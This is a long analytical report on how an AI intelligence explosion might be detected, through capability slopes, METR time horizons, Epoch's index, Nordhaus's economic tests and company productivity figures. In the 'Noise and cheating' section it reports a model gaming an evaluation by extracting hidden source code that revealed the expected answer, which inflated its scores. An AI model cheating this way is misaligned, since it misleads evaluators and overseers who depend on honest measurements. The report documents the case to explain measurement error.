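Here δ is how far the true slope is above 1, σ is the noise in the logarithm of speed, and τ is the spread in the logarithm of capability. The values z1 and z2 depend on how often the test may give a false alarm or miss a real case. Suppose the noise is about 30 percent, and the test may give a false alarm 5 percent of the time and should catch 80 percent of real cases. If capability has doubled, a slope of 1.5 takes 56 measurements to detect and a slope of 1.1 takes about 1,400. After capability has grown a thousandfold, 14 measurements are enough to detect a slope of 1.1, but by then most of the change that people wanted a warning about has already happened.

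### Two futures with the same past

According to Ord, even perfect measurements could not show that a runaway is under way. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on how its speed rises with capability at every level, including levels that no AI has reached. Growth can be weak in one range of capability and much stronger in the next, or the reverse.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows with p = 1.5 and k = 0.5 a year, as in one of the earlier examples. It reaches 100 after 3.6 years. From there it could continue on the same curve, or its percentage growth rate could stop rising, perhaps because generation times have reached their minimum.

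| Year | Acceleration continues | Acceleration stops at year 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 |
| 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 3.8 | 400 | 272 |
| 3.9 | 1,600 | 448 |
| 4 | Infinite | 739 |

At year 3.6, the measured slope is exactly 1.5 in both futures. Jafari and colleagues' formula for the latest date of the singularity gives year 4 in both, but that date is wrong in the second.

A slope below 1 doesn't rule out a later runaway either. Suppose p is 0.5 and k is 2, so that capability again grows from 1 to 100, this time over nine years. If a new research method then raises p to 2, with no sudden jump in speed, capability becomes infinite five years later, and no one could have predicted this from the first nine years of data.

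The theorem behind the test is sound, but it assumes that speed stays above kA^p at every level of capability beyond some threshold. Measurements cover only the levels already reached, so applying the theorem requires an assumption about the shape of the curve at higher levels.

The slope can even stay above 1 forever without a singularity. In Ord's example, the monthly growth rate rises from 10 percent to 20, then 30, and so on. The slope is 1.4 after five months, 1.1 after ten and 1.025 after twenty. It keeps falling towards 1 without reaching it, and capability is finite at every date. Growth in yearly generations can be equally misleading. When capability went from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the earlier example, each gain was the square of the capability before it, so the slope was always 2. Ord's theorem rules out a singularity there because the generation time never shortened.

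Ord still counts a slope above 1 as some evidence for a runaway and a slope below 1 as some evidence against one. But growth near the borderline is very sensitive to small differences, and measurements of intelligence are too rough to detect them.

### One kind of progress, two slopes

The result also depends on the scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks. It finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026.

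*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a different measure, METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time the professionals needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the predicted success rate is one half. It measures how difficult the tasks are and does not measure how long the AI spends on them.

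METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months.

| | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Adds 14 points a year | Doubles every 3.6 months |
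| Speed as the score rises | Stays the same | Rises in proportion |
| Slope | 0 | 1 |

Both measures describe successive generations of the same companies' models. At these rates, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.2 points on the index, so the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon. The index's slope of 0 looks far from a runaway and the horizon's slope of 1 is on the borderline, but neither scale is wrong. Jafari and colleagues recommend running the test on two separate families of benchmarks and checking that the slopes agree, a check that Epoch's and METR's measures would fail.

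METR has some evidence that its own slope is close to 1. For models released from early 2019 to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted the time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected a curve that levels off, because growth showed no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would have given very different final levels.

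### Moving the zero

Jafari and colleagues are right that multiplying every capability score by a positive number leaves their slope unchanged, but wrong that adding a constant does too. If a score A grows exponentially, adding a constant c doesn't affect the speed of improvement, but it changes the score that the speed is compared with, so the slope goes from 1 to 1 + c/A.

| Original score | Original slope | Slope after adding 1 | Slope after subtracting 0.5 |
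|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

Adding a constant cannot make a finite score infinite, so the claim is right about whether a singularity occurs, but it is wrong about the slope, which the test measures. The error shrinks as the score grows, so it is largest early on, when a warning is most useful.

The paper tries to remove the ambiguity by setting capability to 0 on a reference date. Everyone who uses that date then gets the same slope, but choosing another date changes the slope. Exponential growth has a slope below 1 at every later time. If capability grows with p = 2 and starts from 1 on the original scale, the slope stays below 1 until capability on that scale has doubled. The slope is undefined on the reference date itself because zero has no logarithm.

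Another problem is that the paper's recommended index cannot become infinite. It compares an AI's error rate on each benchmark with the lowest possible error rate, and capability rises by one unit each time the average ratio between them falls by a factor of about 2.7. The ratio cannot fall below 1, so if an AI's error rate were ten times the minimum on the reference date, its capability could rise by at most 2.3 units.

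In Epoch AI's index, the choice of zero greatly changes the slope. Epoch estimates that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in the slower period and GPT-5 scored 150 in the faster one. These two points give a rough slope of 3.6, far above the alarm level. But Globaia, which charts the index, points out that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distances between models are meaningful. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the distances would be the same, but GPT-4 would score 26.2 and the slope would be 0.97.

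### Noise and cheating

Estimates of the speed of progress are noisier than estimates of capability, because they depend on small differences between uncertain scores. Only 13 models set records among reasoning models on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026. The record rose by 24 points a year from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, and by 6 points a year from GPT-5.5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. Each score's margin of error spans five or six points, so the apparent slowdown may not be real.

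The time horizon has been just as hard to measure precisely near the top of METR's range. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

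Changing the tasks can also alter the trend. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and new software, and the estimates shifted somewhat, mostly within the earlier margins of error. The November figure of 3.6 months is shorter than the usual estimate of about four, but such a small difference is weak evidence of acceleration because METR has changed the tasks again.

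AI models sometimes get high scores by cheating. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts. In a slope test run on these scores, better cheating might look like faster progress.

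### An infinite time horizon

The average number of tasks between mistakes, the reliability measure described earlier, can reach infinity while an AI improves at an ordinary pace. If the error rate starts at 10 percent and falls by two percentage points a year, this number rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite in the fifth year. The slope on this measure is 2, even though accuracy rises by the same amount each year.

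Ord compares METR's time horizon to a measure of this kind. If an AI had the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, a 50 percent time horizon of 10 hours would mean a chance of about 6.7 percent per hour, and a horizon of 100 hours would mean about 0.7 percent. If the chance reached zero, the horizon would become infinite, and the AI could do a task of any length without failing, as long as it was the kind of task that METR tests.

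Those tasks have mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that they seldom require the AI to use scarce resources carefully and never require it to work with or compete against others. An AI with an infinite horizon might still be uncreative, learn slowly from new examples or be unable to learn on the job. Ord adds that another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computing power. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean faster work, so the horizon could become infinite without shortening the generation time.

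In practice, METR cannot measure time horizons much longer than its longest tasks. From May 2026, its website warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, a limit that applied to its older set of tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a set with much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

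The update also covers work that needs more judgement. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate next is a large part of AI research, so weak judgement could hold back self-improvement even while the time horizon keeps doubling.

### What is still worth measuring

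Changes of pace are still informative if people fix the scale beforehand. The increase from 8 to 15 points a year on Epoch's index does not depend on where zero is, and METR's time horizon showed a similar acceleration of 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. A new training method could explain a single change of pace even if AI were not speeding up AI research. Repeated increases would be harder to explain that way, but anyone judging whether a runaway was under way would also need to know how much of the research AI was doing.

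Forecasters could agree on a testable milestone for acceleration, such as a rise of more than 30 points in the best score on Epoch's index within a year. They would need a rule for revisions, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points.

An advantage of generation time is that everyone measures it in the same unit. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report it, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of training) and later reinforcement learning. Successive reports would show whether each generation was taking less time than the last.

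The NanoGPT speedrun is a small-scale example, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard on standardised hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that participants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 recorded improvements. Anyone can repeat the measurement, but it covers only one part of building a new generation of AI, and companies often use more efficient training to build a better model instead of finishing sooner.

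Past generation times cannot prove a runaway either. In the earlier example of doublings with a three-month floor, the records up to year 3.75 were the same with and without the floor. To learn about a floor before growth reaches it, judges would have to ask engineers what sets the minimum generation time, such as the shortest training run that still produces a better model.

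## Would it show in economic statistics?

If AI transformed the economy, the change should eventually appear in national accounts. Statistical offices publish figures for output, wages and investment, and they have no stake in whether an AI company's claims are true. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus used such figures to make the singularity refutable. He describes it as the point after which progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply, and he dates it to when growth passes 20 percent a year. His tests use public data, so anyone can repeat them.

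### Why substitution matters

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012. Nordhaus points out that this need not speed up the whole economy, because software cannot replace food and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. Whether it does depends on how readily people switch to computing as it gets cheaper.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to everything else. If the elasticity is 1.25, buyers use about 2.4 times as much computing relative to other things, so their relative spending on it rises by 19 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and relative spending falls by 29 percent. As computing keeps getting cheaper, it gradually comes to account for most spending in the economy if the elasticity stays above 1, and for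 very little if it stays below 1.

The switch can happen on the demand side, when consumers buy more information goods. But even if consumers spent all their money on these goods, consumption could grow no faster than productivity in the industries that make them. Nordhaus therefore concludes in a revised version of the paper (2017) that demand alone cannot produce a singularity.

The supply side is different because firms can reinvest what they produce. In Nordhaus's model, output Y comes from labour L and information capital K, such as computers and software, whose efficiency is A:

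Y = F(AK, L)

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L

Here α is roughly capital's share of national income. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, α rises towards 1 and output becomes proportional to AK. Information capital then produces more and steadily better information capital, and the growth rate rises without limit.

Nordhaus ran the model with constant labour, efficiency growth of 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent, and exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although workers' share of income fell towards zero.

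This is double exponential growth, which Kurzweil claimed for computing, and not a mathematical singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a related model in which output does become infinite at a finite date. In that model, the efficiency of capital depends on data that the economy generates, so capital and data growth reinforce each other.

### The tests and their results

Nordhaus applied seven tests to US data in 2015. He revised the list in 2017, dropping three tests and adding two.

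| Test | What the data showed | Result | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods with fast productivity growth | Spending shifted slightly the other way | Negative | 2015 |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative | Both |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive | Both |
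| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | They fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then by 0.5% | Negative | 2015 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slightly | Negative | Both |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software went from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive | Both |
| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative | 2015 |
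| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | It was close to 1 | Ambiguous | 2017 |
| Gains that statistics miss in computing show up in other industries | Productivity elsewhere did not speed up broadly | Negative | 2017 |

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends in a straight line. On that projection, capital's share of income would reach 80 percent in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. He concluded that the singularity was "not near", whereas Roodman's median date was 2047.

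Nordhaus called his projection primitive, and it assumes that AI will replace labour no faster than computers did in the early 2000s. It may overstate progress towards a singularity, because his figures for capital's income include rent from housing and some income from work.

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, objected that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77 percent of information technology, so any gains they made from it would appear in their own output. Consumers' purchases of it came to about 2.5 percent of GDP. He calculated that understating productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.025 points, but the correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5 percent of 10). An error of 0.25 points would matter when measured productivity grows by about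 1 percent a year, but it could not hide growth near 20 percent.

A more serious problem is that the model doesn't include an intelligence explosion. Capital becomes 10 percent more efficient each year however capable AI becomes. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, notes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. The tests are therefore better at detecting cheap machines that replace workers than AI that speeds up its own development. Explosive growth also doesn't always require an elasticity above 1. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, found that it can happen with an elasticity of exactly 1 if AI does both research and ordinary work.

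### What the figures showed by 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats three of Nordhaus's six revised tests and adds other measures. In July 2026 the lab rated its twelve indicators as follows:

| Evidence for explosive growth | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
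| Neutral | Growth of output; two measures of productivity growth; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. The two "strong" ratings are weaker than they sound because the lab compares recent values with the range it would expect if each series had stayed around its 2010 level, and counts anything at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence. A share that keeps rising at its old pace can therefore be rated "strong". The lab describes both of these indicators as continuing their historical trends, and Nordhaus found the same two trends before modern AI existed.

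Investment figures can also rise before AI has replaced anyone. Computing equipment's share of business equipment has returned to levels last seen in the early 2000s. A company that builds a data centre adds to this share at once, whether or not the computers turn out to be useful.

The lab left out Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise or fall. In an economy that runs on capital alone, each machine would produce increasing amounts, so the ratio might fall. Nordhaus's equation supports this objection. Once output is proportional to AK, output per unit of K grows as fast as A. Even after adjusting capital for quality, the ratio would level off instead of rising ever faster.

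Economists also disagree about interest rates. Nordhaus expected them to fall to zero as growth accelerated, while the Stanford researchers expect them to rise. Rising rates fit Nordhaus's equation better, since each unit of capital earns more. They could also be an early signal, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they will want a higher return for doing it.

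Productivity is the most disputed measure. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford lab's director, saw a productivity revival and a small group of firms using AI to finish weeks of work in hours. Five months later, his lab's tracker still showed productivity growth in line with recent levels.

The think tank CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes much of the recent improvement in labour productivity, which is output divided by hours worked, to falling hours. In the 1990s, by contrast, rising output led the acceleration from its first year. If hours were falling because AI is replacing workers, the industries that use AI most should show the largest productivity gains, but CSIS found that they do not.

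AI was also used in only a small part of all work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that 5.7 percent of US working hours in mid-2025 involved generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. If people had produced twice as much in those hours, the result would have been a one-time rise in total output of less than 6 percent. Use has probably grown since then.

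Even Kurzweil admits in his 2024 book that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes the book, in which he calls the slowdown a great economic mystery.

### Tasks that resist automation

One explanation is that progress in some tasks makes the others more important. The economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-growing services expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggesting that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

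Suppose each unit of output initially takes an hour of work, half on tasks that machines can speed up and half on tasks they cannot. Productivity rises by 30 percent a year on the first kind of task and by 1 percent a year on the second. The number of workers stays the same, and every unit of output still needs both kinds of task.

| Year | Productivity in automated tasks | Share of work in other tasks | Output | Growth over the next year |
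|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 13.7% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 78% | 1.64 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 14 | 93% | 2.05 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 190 | 99% | 2.42 | 1.1% |

After 20 years the automated tasks are almost free, but output has risen less than two and a half times. Growth is highest at first, then falls almost to the growth rate of the tasks machines cannot improve.

Aghion and his co-authors also allow machines to take over more tasks as time passes. In a simple version of their model, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, output is

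Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

where β is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. However many machines there are, output stays below L/(1 − β)². This limit is 4L when machines do half the tasks and 100L when they do nine-tenths. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the limit rises by about 2 percent a year. Automation can therefore continue for a century and produce steady growth, with no acceleration for a statistician to find.

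The limit disappears only when machines do everything. Nordhaus gives the example of an aeroplane, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. He also notes that people keep inventing new tasks, so AI that could do all the work of 2016 might still be unable to do some newer work. Superintelligent machines could still come to do everything if they automated tasks faster than new ones appeared.

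Davidson and colleagues model an economy without these bottlenecks and find that AI needs to automate only 13 percent of tasks in every sector, including research, for growth to explode. They think bottlenecks matter in reality and would weaken the effect, though automating new tasks quickly enough could make up for it.

### Growth of 30 percent a year

Some economists use 30 percent annual growth in world output as the threshold for "explosive growth". Tom Davidson chose this figure in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy because it is about ten times the recent rate. The world economy doubles in about 23 years if it grows 3 percent a year. At 30 percent, it doubles in less than three years and grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade.

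Annual economic growth above 30 percent is a far easier milestone to check than superintelligence, because statistical offices already measure output. The milestone should refer to the whole world, since a small country can grow that fast without AI. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 because of new oil fields. The milestone should also require several years of such growth, to exclude a rebound from a war or a pandemic.

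Fast growth could also happen without an intelligence explosion. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) found that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate even if machines only made more machines without improving them. Crossing the threshold would therefore show that the economy had been transformed, but not whether an intelligence explosion was the cause.

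The statistics could also lag far behind events in AI laboratories. Suppose the AI industry makes up 0.1 percent of world output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year. World growth would be 3.1 percent in the first year, 3.7 percent in the fourth and 5.6 percent in the sixth, and would not pass 30 percent until the tenth.

Even this example depends on valuing the industry's output at constant prices. National accounts value goods by what people pay for them, so a large fall in the price of AI services would reduce their weight in the total. Research that a company keeps for its own use might barely appear in the accounts until it led to a product.

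Economic statistics could show no visible break when an economy crosses the point at which runaway growth becomes possible. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an economy just above their threshold might take many decades to approach infinite output. One of their rough calculations gives six years if software is fully automated and there is a little automation elsewhere, but it ignores bottlenecks.

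Ordinary economic growth is therefore weak evidence against a runaway that began in the past year or two, because the figures would look much the same either way. It becomes stronger evidence over a longer period. In the example of the industry that doubles every year, growth still below 4 percent in the tenth year would show that the doubling had stopped or that the industry's output was worth much less than expected.

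## How strongly does AI speed up AI research now?

An intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, possibly years before it appeared in national accounts. Some companies now publish figures on how much of their code AI writes, how often it completes research tasks and how much faster their staff think they work. These figures cover only the start of the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Whether that loop can cause an intelligence explosion depends on how much of AI's help with research carries through to the next generation of AI.

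### Three links

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links:

- a more capable AI raises research effort, meaning the combined contribution of people, AI agents and the computing power they use for experiments;
- more research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computation to train an AI of a given ability;
- more efficient algorithms make the next AI more capable.

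They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. The strength of the whole loop is

S = e × r × c

where e is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point of capability, r is the returns ratio, and c converts a proportional rise in efficiency back into points. S is the number of further points that one extra point eventually produces. If S is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last, and progress accelerates without more people or chips. If S is below 1, the rounds shrink and the effect dies away.

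A large speedup in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in AI capability. Suppose a new model lets engineers write code twice as fast, and writing code is a third of research work. Research then takes five-sixths as long, which is a 20 percent speedup. By the paper's estimates, that eventually makes algorithms 20 percent more efficient and adds about 1.2 points of capability. If the new model was 1 point better than the old one, the loop would sustain itself. If it was 5 points better, those 5 points would lead to a gain of 1.2, which would lead to a gain of about 0.3.

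An r above 1 was enough for a runaway in the earlier model where AI did all the research. It is not enough while people still do much of the work, because better AI then raises research effort by less.

### A rough estimate

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from two growth rates. The efficiency of training algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, judging by staff and chip numbers, so r is about 1. They set c at 6.5, based on how scores on Epoch's index rise with training computation. This assumes that a more efficient algorithm has the same effect on capability as more computation. With these values, S passes 1 when e passes 1/6.5, which means each point increases research effort by more than about 15 percent.

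Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, while 15 percent per point would have required more than a ninefold gain. At 9 percent, one extra point leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to a smaller gain in turn, adding about 1.3 further points in total.

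The economists conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They think 9 percent is probably too high, because the staff were estimating their own productivity and human work is only one part of research effort. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be about 4 percent a point.

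The threshold is just as uncertain, because other researchers have published different estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The table applies the same formula to those estimates, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per point | Is 9 percent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% | No |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% | No |
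| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | No |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

The tenfold estimate covers all stages of AI development, while the lowest covers only pretraining at the largest scale. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has improved faster than research effort, which also implies an r above 1. But effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r unless efficiency kept up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1 percent or less.

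Two of the paper's authors later called the estimate in METR's staff note "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Company budgets offer another way to estimate the first link. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the research budget shows how much that input contributes. Older studies imply that one extra point of capability has the same effect as running about 15 to 30 percent more AI systems as researchers. To reach the 15 percent threshold, a company would therefore have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running these systems, but no company publishes the share it spends on this.

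### Money, chips and connected loops

The estimate above holds chips and data fixed, but better AI brings in money that companies spend on more of both. In 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek worked out when a network of feedback loops like this accelerates. For each pair of inputs, they consider how much a 1 percent rise in one speeds up the accumulation of the other. They arrange these effects in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

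An example with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in software efficiency speeds up software progress by 0.8 percent and chip production by 0.4 percent, while a 1 percent rise in the stock of chips speeds up chip production by 0.6 percent and software progress by 0.3 percent. Neither input can sustain an acceleration alone, because software's effect on its own progress falls short of 1 by 0.2 and that of chips by 0.4. But the two accelerate together because the product of these shortfalls, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, is less than the product of their effects on each other, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The eigenvalue is about 1.06.

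Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their rough estimate, partly because they expect those loops to be slower. The total feedback over several years could therefore be stronger than they estimate.

It could also be weaker if the supply of chips stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible consequence with an extreme model:

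C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but any further rise in A adds nothing. A company in that position would have to find algorithms that made better use of small training runs. Companies may have found few of these so far simply because they could afford larger runs.

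### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic published some of the most detailed company figures in June 2026. Mythos Preview, in the table, was its most capable model that spring.

| Result | How Anthropic measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Lines added to the company's codebase that it could attribute to Claude | Counts lines, whatever their value |
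| Engineers merged 8 times as much code | Lines per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Overstates productivity, as Anthropic accepts |
| Research staff produced 4 times as much | Median estimate of 130 employees, comparing work with Mythos Preview and work without AI | Relies on people's own impressions |
| Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks | Another copy of Claude judged each session | AI grades AI |
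| Mythos Preview chose a better next step 64% of the time | Claude compared its suggestion with a researcher's at 129 points | Includes only points where the researcher had taken a detour |

The first figure is fairly cautious. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Automatic tools also produced some of the lines that Anthropic did not attribute to Claude, so people typed less than a fifth of the total. These figures don't measure how much sooner a better model arrives. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck.

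The last figure depends heavily on how Anthropic chose the cases. At another 127 points, where the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026 is still informative, because both models were tested on the same cases.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product it is measuring. Anthropic expects the true productivity gain was somewhat less than fourfold, since METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025 found that AI made them less productive.

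### Easy gains first

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached a 52-fold speed-up less than a year later. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, was much less favourable to AI. It started from a record set in March 2026, after volunteers had made dozens of improvements. According to The Decoder, METR let each of six AI models spend up to $10,000. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, to gain another 1 percent, and that they spend most of that time on ideas that fail. The AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they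 had spent a few thousand dollars.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. This would explain why the two tests gave different results, since Anthropic's starting code has many easy improvements left and the speedrun record has few. Anthropic warns that its result depends on how much the starting code can be improved and does not measure a real training speed-up.

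A loop in which AI improves AI would last only if each new model found improvements that the previous one missed. Easy gains alone would produce a short burst of progress.

Anthropic has also tested Claude on a less routine problem, how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 percent of a performance gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

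### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026 OpenAI announced it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the claim relied on OpenAI's own metrics. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so outside judges could accept OpenAI's data and still disagree about whether the system qualified.

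Over the preceding six months, agents had needed human intervention at least once in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Since this counts only successes, agents must have completed fewer than half of all their attempts at such tasks without help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

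By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This measures how long the agents ran, which may have little to do with how much research they completed. Epoch AI argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, raw inputs or ways to divide work among many researchers and combine the results. If coordination is scarcer, extra agents will add little until someone finds better ways to organise them.

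OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025. But they had more computing power too, so the company could not attribute the whole increase to AI. High-level planning still made up a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI believed agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but expected overall progress to rise by less than these measures did.

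Events in August suggest that computing power was scarce. OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and over the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power this freed. Researchers evidently had plenty of other work to run on the chips, so producing ideas faster would not by itself have sped everything up.

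### A test by outside researchers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on research with no score to maximise. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

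The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did handle all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the study's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

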